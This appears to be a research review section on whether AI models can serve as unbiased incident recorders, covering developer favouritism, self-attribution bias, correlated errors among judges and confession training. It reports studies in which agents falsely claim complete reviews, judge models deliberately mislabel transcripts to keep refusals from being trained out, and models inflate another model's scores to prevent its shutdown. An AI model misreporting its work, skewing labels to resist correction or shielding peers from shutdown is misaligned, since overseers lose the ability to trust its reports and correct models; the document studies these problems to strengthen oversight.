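### How models treat criticism of their developer

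Finke and Casper tested that last possibility. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, along with 25 prompts. Other models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourably it treated the company. The researchers then estimated how much more favourably each company's models treated stories about their own company, adjusting for how favourable each model was in general, how bad each story was, the prompt, and the model doing the scoring. They had registered the main analysis in advance.

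Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their developers, but found no such bias in models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. On a scale where 1 is the maximum possible bias, the estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI, or about 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points on the five-point scale. The newest models from each of these four companies were the least biased, possibly because they were better at noticing that they were being tested. The study does not establish the cause of the bias. A company might train its models to protect its reputation, or the bias might be a side effect of training on text by its employees or arise in some other unintended way.

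Many of the prompts asked for advice, such as whether to boycott the company. But one asked for a summary, and another asked for a rating from 0 to 10 of how bad the story made the company look, which is close to what a recorder does. The main results average over all 25 prompts, so they do not show whether the bias affects plain summaries.

Anthropic's models appeared to doubt that a story was real in 22% of their answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. These figures come from a keyword search that picks up some false matches. A model that rejected true reports about its own developer more often than true reports about other companies would miss more of its developer's incidents, which would bias the record even if it rated every accepted report fairly.

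The scoring models graded answers about their own developer no differently from other answers, even though they knew which company each story was about. Models from the same companies did favour their own developer when they discussed the stories freely. The scoring models' detailed written criteria may have helped, which would be encouraging for databases that classify incidents by fixed rules. However, these models were grading how favourable an answer was, not how serious an incident was.

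Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested the effect of labels by asking coding agents to grade a file of answers that all came from one model but were attributed to several. Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labelled as Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled as GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label on one of the two sets of answers. The agents mostly gave users no indication that the labels had influenced them. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Removing the labels would be more reliable, at least when the text itself does not reveal which model wrote it.

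Anthropic ran a similar test in which Claude models rated transcripts with and without being told that Claude had written them, according to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 showed somewhat less. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview shifted their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This is the closest published test to an AI recorder's job, and its result for the stronger models is reassuring. However, it measures only the effect of telling a model that Claude wrote the transcript, and a model could still share the assumptions of other models in its family without being told. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this objection to a later Anthropic assessment, in which most of the evaluators were Claude models.

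None of these studies compares models' severity ratings of real incidents with expert ratings, developer by developer. Such a study would need far more than the ten incidents in the MIT tracker's pilot to detect biases of the size Finke and Casper found.

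## Whether models go easy on actions presented as their own

Developers often ask a coding agent to review its own changes, or to say at the end of a run whether anything went wrong. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model judges an action more leniently when it is presented as the model's own than when the model sees the same action in a new conversation. They call the difference self-attribution bias. It differs from self-preference because the model judges a single action rather than choosing between two texts.

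### One action in three positions

A conversation with a language model alternates between the user's turns and the model's. Khullar and colleagues kept the action fixed and changed where it appeared:

- Baseline: the action is in the user's message in a new conversation, usually with no word about who produced it.
- Same turn: the model produces the action and rates it within one response.
- Previous turn: the action is in an earlier response of the model's, and the user then asks for a rating.

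Since the action stays the same, its quality and style cannot explain a change in the rating. The researchers also varied which model had actually produced the action. Sometimes the model rated its own action, and sometimes the researchers inserted another model's action into the conversation as if the rating model had produced it.

In the first coding task, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated their correctness out of 10. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked. In the second, the researchers planted comments in the code that encouraged insecure practices, such as unsafe shell commands. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice, then asked the model how risky each patch was and whether to approve it.

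Two more tasks involved computer use. One used 200 prewritten situations, half of them phishing or scam emails. The other put the model in charge of a simulated company email account, from which it could leak confidential documents.

The ten models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B from Google, and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and two open gpt-oss models from OpenAI. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

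### How much worse the ratings became

Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones with AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(working > broken) + ½ P(working = broken)

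A perfect rater has an AUROC of 1 and a guesser has 0.5. Suppose a model rates three working patches 9, 8 and 7, and two broken ones 6 and 3. The working patch is rated higher in all six pairs of a working and a broken patch, so AUROC is 1. If every rating rose by a point, AUROC would stay at 1 because the order would not change. But if only the higher-rated broken patch rose, from 6 to 8, it would be below the 9, tied with the 8 and above the 7. Since a tie counts as half, AUROC would fall to 4.5/6, or 0.75.

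When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the previous-turn format, so the share of pairs in which a broken patch outranked a working one rose from about 1% to 11% and 8%. As in the example, the AUROC fell because ratings of broken patches rose more than ratings of working ones. This may be only because ratings of working patches had less room to rise, but the bad actions would still stand out less to a recorder.

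GPT-5 could tell the broken patches apart almost perfectly in the baseline, so a lack of ability does not explain its failure in the other two positions. Neither does a blind spot shared by every copy of GPT-5, because that would have lowered the baseline too.

In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted advice. In the email simulation, Claude Opus sometimes rated the risk of a real document leak 9 or 10 in a new conversation and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

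Varying how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the insecure patches had no consistent effect on the bias.

### What sets it off

Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect on its ratings. In new conversations, average ratings of an insecure patch typically differed by no more than half a point whether the prompt attributed it to the model, to another model or to nobody. The same researchers later compared baseline ratings across models and also found little sign that models favoured their own patches. The large shifts appeared when a model had actually produced the action and saw it in its own turn.

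The pattern has exceptions. Models also underrated the risk of the 200 prewritten computer-use situations, which none of them had produced. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had made them click it. But seven of the ten models rated prewritten essays more harshly on average when the essays were presented as their own, Gemma by 2.4 points. The evidence for a general bias is therefore strongest for live actions and much weaker for text that researchers presented as a model's own.

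Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendency to defend a decision once they have made it, but they do not establish the cause. They also did not test long runs with many steps, where most serious incidents happen.

When an agent reports on its own run at the end of that run, the incident record is exposed to this bias. A fresh instance that receives the transcript from a user largely avoids it, even if it is an identical copy of the agent. Anthropic's experiment with Mythos 5 is consistent with this, since fresh instances recognised evidence that the original instance had explained away.

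Asking the original agent takes less computation than asking a fresh instance, because the computer can reuse the work it has already done on the transcript. A fresh instance can also fail in the other ways. Anthropic's monitor, for example, was separate from the agent whose transcript it read, and it still accepted Mythos 5's excuse.

### Why stored examples overrate self-reports

Developers usually test how well a model reports on itself by inserting collected examples of bad behaviour as its earlier turns and counting how many it flags. This test can almost entirely miss a model's leniency towards its own actions. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, AUROC stayed at 0.99.

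In an invented example, a company has 100 stored transcripts of misbehaviour by an older model. It presents each one to its current model as the model's own work, and the model rates the risk of 90 of them at 5 or more, the threshold for sending a case to a person. The company concludes that self-reports catch 90% of incidents. In live use, however, the model rates its own actions two points lower. If 30 of the 90 transcripts were rated 5 or 6, similar live cases would fall below the threshold, and self-reports would catch 60% of incidents, a difference the stored test would not reveal.

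The test would have to use actions the current model took, presented in the format the developer uses in practice. This is easy for broken code but difficult for serious incidents, because the developer may have very few examples of them from its newest model.

### What agents' reports get wrong

Several studies have checked agents' ordinary reports against their logs. They show how much exaggeration an incident record would contain if it relied on such reports. They do not isolate self-attribution bias, however, because an agent may also exaggerate out of carelessness or because its training rewarded reports that sounded finished.

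In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents failed to cover at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

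Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. When the researchers required agents to delegate part of the work to subagents, coverage improved, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

A recorder that searches a folder of transcripts for incidents does much the same job. If it skips some transcripts but reports a complete search, it creates a coverage gap and hides it. A company can avoid this by checking which files the recorder opened, as Smyth and colleagues did, instead of relying on its report. Their rates may overstate how common the problem is in general, since they made the scenarios demanding after simpler ones failed to bring out the behaviour.

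Reports from real work are less alarming but still unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%). In a separate set of claims that agents withdrew after a user objected, 69% overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its new code discarded every instruction for creating them.

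Omission is harder to judge, because a summary has to leave most things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that agents' reports in 5,851 real sessions mentioned about one action in eleven. The share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction, so a low share was not a warning sign. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done.

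Models were more candid in other tests. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small Qwen model faced coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and it did not hide a failure in any of 36 runs. It edited the contradictory test in nine runs of one version, but said so each time. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that, in 12 runs each, most of 14 agent configurations never declared the job done after taking a shortcut. Both studies used small repositories, which give a model less to skip or forget.

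A separate model with access to the log can catch many of the false claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log, using a list of common kinds of misreporting. On 419 real reports it reached a macro-F1 of 93%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims, so the instructions mattered as well as the use of a separate model.

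### Training models to confess

The best case for self-reports comes from models trained to give them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that follows its answer with a second output, called a confession. There the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed and reports whether the answer followed them. During training, the confession is rewarded only for honesty, and admitting a failure never reduces the reward for the answer.

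In one task, the model had to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" regardless of their real length, which fooled a weak grader. In its confession, it admitted the counts were wrong. As training went on, the model's answers fooled the grader more often, but its confessions became more accurate, even though an equally weak grader scored them.

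In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this by how much harder it is to solve a problem honestly than to confess to a trick. If an honest solution to a hard problem succeeds 10% of the time and a trick succeeds 50% of the time, the trick earns more reward. Admitting the trick afterwards is easy, and so is verifying the admission. An honest confession therefore earns more than a lie that succeeds half the time, as long as the confession is rewarded more than half the time.

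Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of all cases, it would have failed to confess 11% of its misbehaviour (4.4/40), which is still a good result.

However, a recorder could not rely on confessions alone. OpenAI found that in nearly all the missed cases, the model did not realise it had done anything wrong. Many incidents are of this kind. For example, an agent that mistakes a live website for a practice copy does not know it has anything to confess. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly but never raise a problem that nobody asked about. On one test, where models deliberately underperformed, confessions seemed to get worse with training,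 mostly because the model admitted its wrong answers without saying why it gave them.

Barak and colleagues also give a reason to ask the original agent: unlike a fresh instance, the confessing model still has access to the internal state behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. That advantage has to be weighed against self-attribution bias, since a confession is a judgement on a previous turn. In January they said it was an open question how confessions about a model's own transcripts compare with confessions about another model's. Training could reduce the bias, but Khullar and colleagues did not test a model trained to confess.

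In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a simpler method. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer had been right. They then gave it a goal in its instructions, such as sharing a user's location, and told it to keep the goal secret. When questioned, the trained model admitted having such a goal almost every time and rarely invented one, for an F1 of 0.98. GPT-4.1 without this training always denied having one, for an F1 of 0.

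The model was admitting what its instructions contained, whether or not it had acted on them, but an incident record needs to cover what an agent did, often without being instructed to. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the training also leads the model to make more factual mistakes on questions like those in its training. In *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior*, researchers instead taught agents to call a reporting tool while deceiving someone, which would leave an entry in the log before the run ended.

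A model that admits failure in a special channel may not do so in its ordinary reports. OpenAI had trained earlier models to admit failure on impossible tasks, but Smyth and colleagues found that the later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. A company that wants confessions in its record would have to request them separately rather than rely on the agent's summary.

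### Protecting another model on purpose

Self-attribution bias can occur without intent to mislead, and starting a new conversation largely removes it. Knowingly shielding another model is a different problem, because a model can do it in a new conversation and with a full understanding of the transcript it is reading.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) produced this behaviour in an experiment reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping to maintain a system for surveilling citizens. Judge models had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant", and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The judges were told in the prompt that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train such refusals out of future models.

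Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its answers and Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would discourage the behaviour, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts had not changed, so the stated use of the label must have influenced the verdict. In some cases the judge wrote in its reasoning that "non-compliant" was the literal answer, then answered "compliant" to protect the behaviour.

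Four judges from other developers were wrong in 1% to 14% of answers under the original prompt. Lynch and colleagues chose behaviour that Claude models tend to value and did not search for equivalents that would tempt other models, so this result does not show that the other judges would be safer recorders. The motive seems to be approval of the refusal more than loyalty to a related model. A recorder with the same motive might accurately report a related model's thefts but leave out an act of disobedience that it approved of.

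A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut the rate of wrong labels to 6.7% for Mythos Preview and to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the other Claude judges, though several judges often declined to answer. When given the original definition and an explicit option to abstain, the Claude judges mostly abstained, but some still gave the wrong label in up to 26.7% of answers. For an incident record, an abstention is much better than a false entry because a person can follow it up. A company could also leave the consequences out of the recorder's instructions, or repeat Lynch's test by describing different consequences and checking whether the labels change.

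Potter and colleagues studied a more direct kind of protection in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). Eight models worked on tasks in which honest work would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown without being told to, for instance by inflating the other model's scores. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the models had learned of their relationship with the other model from documents they came across during the task (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

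*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed that a model tended to protect another more when the two had worked well together, but could not confirm the size of the effect. It also tested four models with a human employee, who would lose their job, in place of the threatened model. They protected the human about as much, which suggests that they were reluctant to harm a colleague rather than especially loyal to other AI systems. A model with that reluctance might soften an incident report about a human or an AI if it knew that the report would get them dismissed or shut down.

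## How often different models make the same mistake

A recorder that favours no developer can still miss an incident because it makes the same mistake as the agent. Using a model from another company only helps with this if it tends to make different mistakes. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistake, mostly with exam questions and short claims that have known answers.

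### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from over 350 models to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

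With other factors held constant, two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 2.2 points more often on the HELM leaderboard. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. The same difference in accuracy added about 5 points on Hugging Face.

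Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

When models agree on a wrong answer, the mistake is sometimes in the answer key. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on a difficult exam and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers these cases exceptional, but expert labels for incidents are much less reliable than exam keys. In the MIT tracker's pilot, the two human reviewers agreed only fairly well on severity. If several recorders contradict an expert's label in the same way, somebody should check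 the label.

Kim's measure doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a transcript contains an incident. Two models that both get such a question wrong must have given the same answer, so the match rate would always be 100%. The relevant measure for these questions is how often both models are wrong on the same one.

### Correcting for accuracy

Simply counting how often two models agree does not answer that either, because good models agree whenever they are both right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as the kappa in the MIT study:

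κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The difference is in the chance term. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options, it is

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The first part is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so it can distinguish a confident answer from a near tie.)

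Suppose two models agree on 80% of four-option questions. If each is 80% accurate, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65, and κ is about 0.42. If each is 60% accurate, chance agreement is about 0.41 and κ is about 0.66. The less accurate pair is more alike by this measure because less of its agreement comes from both models being right.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 models to exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. The higher marks were partly deserved, since accurate models resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's,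 although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

A judge model without an answer key has to rely on its own answers, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, even if it has no preference for familiar text. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were incorrect.

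Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. All of these results come from multiple-choice questions, and they do not claim to have established the cause.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) covers the yes-or-no case, in which two models judge the same claims separately. It focuses on the share of false claims that both accept. For an incident record, the false claim could be "nothing went wrong here" about a transcript in which something did. The rate would then be the share of incidents that both models miss.

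The formula takes only a few steps to derive. Let E₁ equal 1 when the first model accepts a false claim and 0 when it rejects one, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate we want. By definition, the covariance of E₁ and E₂ is that average minus p₁p₂. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

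P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is what correlation between errors adds. The table applies the formula to 1,000 hypothetical incidents. It uses the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

| Pair of recorders | Error rates | ρ | Share both miss | Missed by both, out of 1,000 |
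|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% and 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| Same family | 10% and 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 42 |
| Different families | 10% and 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 33 |
| Same family, one twice as accurate | 10% and 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 29 |

Changing the family reduces the number of incidents both models miss by nine, while halving one model's error rate reduces it by 13. Accuracy can therefore matter more than diversity. But this assumes that the upgrade doesn't make the two models' errors more correlated, and Kim and Goel's results suggest that it might. If the correlation ρ rose above about 0.43, halving the error rate would help less than changing the family. Above about 0.57, the upgraded pair would jointly miss more incidents than the original pair.

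### What pairing across families achieved

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J) on five sets of claims, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical inference and film reviews. They examined the models' yes-or-no answers and trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims. A logistic probe uses logistic regression to find a boundary between the activations for true and false claims.

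| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Both accept, same family | Both accept, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both probes, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was about the same for the two kinds of pair, and with logistic probes it was slightly higher across families. This is partly because two families had only one model each. Those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, the share with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With mass-mean probes it was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across families, but that difference disappeared among pairs of models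 similar in size.

The formula gives the other reason. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so reducing it modestly would lower them by at most about one percentage point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A company that picked its second recorder by family alone would ignore most of that variation.

The family comparison has an important limitation here because it relies on probes of a model's activations, while a recorder normally writes a verdict and nobody reads its activations. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with written answers in general, after adjusting the answers so that both said "true" equally often. Two models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time in their written answers, compared with 9.1% for mass-mean probes. The rate was lower for probes because they were more accurate. Their errors were about as correlated as those of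 the written answers (0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers).

### Stronger models from rival companies

More recent models give less reason to expect that a model from another company will avoid the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 pairs from a general benchmark, the three were 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The formula gives nearly the same result. With that correlation and error rates of 8%, two judges would both be wrong on about 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

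The judges did worse on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. At those rates, two judges would both be wrong on about 21% of pairs, so a second judge would repeat roughly 70% of the first one's errors. Safety preferences resemble incident classification more than exam questions do, because reasonable people can disagree about the right answer. Some of the errors may therefore be reasonable judgments that differ from the label.

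Sol also read most of the transcripts in the investigation of OpenAI's agents. These results suggest that a second analyst from Anthropic or xAI would have caught fewer of Sol's mistakes than one might hope, although choosing between two responses is very different from reading a long log.

Across all the frontier judges in the study, the average error correlation on the general benchmark was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier and small open models was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong 34% of the time, which limits the benefit of pairing a strong recorder with a weak one. Based on the average error rates, two frontier judges would both be wrong on about 5.5% of pairs, and a frontier judge and a small one on about 4.8%. A frontier judge and a small one would also disagree on about 35% of pairs, compared with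 11% for two frontier judges, and someone would have to settle those disagreements.

### Shared training or shared difficulty

Two models' errors can be correlated simply because some incidents are harder to catch than others, so a high correlation does not prove that the models learned the same mistake. Suppose that 80 of 100 incidents are so obvious that no model misses them, and the other 20 are so obscure that every model has a 50% chance of missing each one. Two models that err independently would each miss 10 incidents on average, and 5 of those, on average, would be the same. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.44 across the 100 incidents.

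The evidence is divided on how much question difficulty explains why models make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues think errors probably concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, which would explain why changing model families helps little. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among frontier judges stayed the same on the general benchmark and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the safety data. However, they measured difficulty by how well the small open models had done, so the adjustment would miss cases that are easy for small models but confusing for large ones.

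*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even language models and decision models, a different kind of judge, made correlated errors when grading work against a rubric. It lists several possible causes that its data cannot separate, including overly literal reading, conventions that the rubric left unstated, and a tendency to avoid the top levels. That tendency could be especially harmful in an incident record, because two recorders that avoid the top of a severity scale would agree that a catastrophe was moderate. This would look like leniency even if their ratings did not depend on whose system was involved.

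### A check that needs no answer key

All these measurements require knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that works when nobody knows them. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. In one pair, the claims are that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, whichever is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error.

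Counting these double contradictions gives a minimum for the shared error rate. In an example from the paper, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true statement. The count includes only these 6, so the minimum is 6%, while the real rate is 10%.

In the other four pairs, both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. The answers are perfectly consistent, so without labels they look the same as those of two models that are right, and more unlabelled data would not help. The check therefore cannot give a useful maximum for shared errors, because everything the two models agree on could be wrong.

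How much the check finds depends heavily on the model. It first caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset, but largely because the models said "yes" too readily and so contradicted themselves. After a correction for this, it caught 30% to 78%. For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted after the correction was false, but the check could guarantee only that at least 2% to 11% was. The check finds least in the most consistent models, which are the ones a company would most want to use.

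A company could try this on transcripts by asking a recorder whether an agent had permission to use an account and, separately, whether it lacked permission. That would expose careless answers, but probably not a recorder that had accepted a good excuse, because its answers would be consistent. Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that the internet was simulated. If asked separately whether the systems were simulated and whether they were real, it might well have answered yes to the first question and no to the second. A second recorder that accepted the claim would have done the same.

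The two statements also have to be exact opposites. "The agent sabotaged the backup" and "the agent made an honest mistake" can both be false if the agent was reckless, so a recorder could reject both without contradicting itself. Severity is harder still, because people may not agree that either of two opposing statements is true.

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for ways to find the shared errors that remain. They ranked the jointly accepted claims by the uncertainty of the less confident of two logistic probes. In the most uncertain tenth, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. Classifiers trained to spot shared errors reached an AUROC of up to 0.82 on familiar data but only about 0.65 on new datasets. Using both models' activations worked no better than using one model's. A more accurate probe worked best, which again favours accuracy over diversity.

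### The closest evidence from transcripts

Exam questions and short claims are very different from a log of several hundred actions, where the evidence may be spread across many entries and the agent has given its own explanation. Gorbett and colleagues also note that their models judged fixed claims, and that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. Several studies are closer to a recorder's work, but none measures error correlation between incident recorders.

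*Taxi* (2026) analyses an experiment that resembles triage. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 examined 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for vulnerabilities. Each agent could search the code before deciding whether a warning was real. All four were wrong about 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the shared errors came from a single repository whose labels may be faulty. Without that repository, all four were wrong about 309 warnings, compared with an expected 65, which is still nearly five times as many.

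That is good evidence that three companies' models share errors in a multi-step task, but it is weaker evidence about missed incidents. Only 11% of the warnings, or about 300, were real. At least 270 of the 574 shared errors must therefore have been false alarms, and the published figures do not show how many real vulnerabilities all four agents dismissed. The comparison with independent errors also does not adjust for difficulty.

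*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) examines how automatic judges treat failed work by stronger and weaker agents. One dataset contains 1,106 runs by four web agents, with experts' verdicts on whether each run succeeded. All 15 judges passed failed runs by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, by an average of 5 percentage points. All 15 were stricter with the weakest agent, a Llama model. In a second dataset, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged code patches by 35 agents. After adjusting for the task, they passed failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half.

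These judges are biased in the same direction, but that does not establish that they made mistakes on the same runs. A shared bias would still be enough to distort an incident record over time. Suppose an old agent and its more capable successor each cause 100 incidents, and every available recorder misses 20 of the old agent's and 40 of the successor's. Recorded incidents would fall from 80 to 60, and a recorder from another company would show the same fall.

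A bias that evaluators share can look like self-preference in one of them. One Claude judge in Li's data passed Claude's failed runs 5.7 points more often than other agents' failed runs, but the average difference for all 15 evaluators was nearly as large.

Judges don't share every error. In Li's third dataset, of customer-service conversations, one judge reversed the ranking of two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored. In *iOSWorld* (2026), several models re-scored 128 phone-agent runs that people had already graded. GPT-5.4 tended to fail runs that people had passed, while every other judge tended to pass runs that people had failed. A strict judge and a lenient one will seldom be wrong about the same run. Such pairs exist, but the company would have to find them by testing.

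### Measuring it on incident reports

No one has measured how often different models make the same mistake on public incident databases, although much of the material needed is available. Mengesha and colleagues tested a single model and recommend adding a second model and a second run. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, three models voted on each report's category, and a person then settled the right category for 1,200 reports. The combined labels were correct 93% of the time in two categories but only 13% in another, which covers attacks on the databases that models use to look up text. The models often confused these attacks with incidents of poisoned data. They may have shared this error, but the accuracy of a combined vote doesn't show which models were wrong together.

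The three models' votes and the human decisions would be enough to calculate how strongly the models' errors correlate. For each pair of models, one would mark each model's vote on every report as right or wrong, then correlate the two lists. The reviewer recorded one judgement before seeing the votes and a final one afterwards. The first would be the safer one to mark the votes against. If all three models made the same mistake and the reviewer then adopted their answer, marking against the final judgement would count that mistake as correct.

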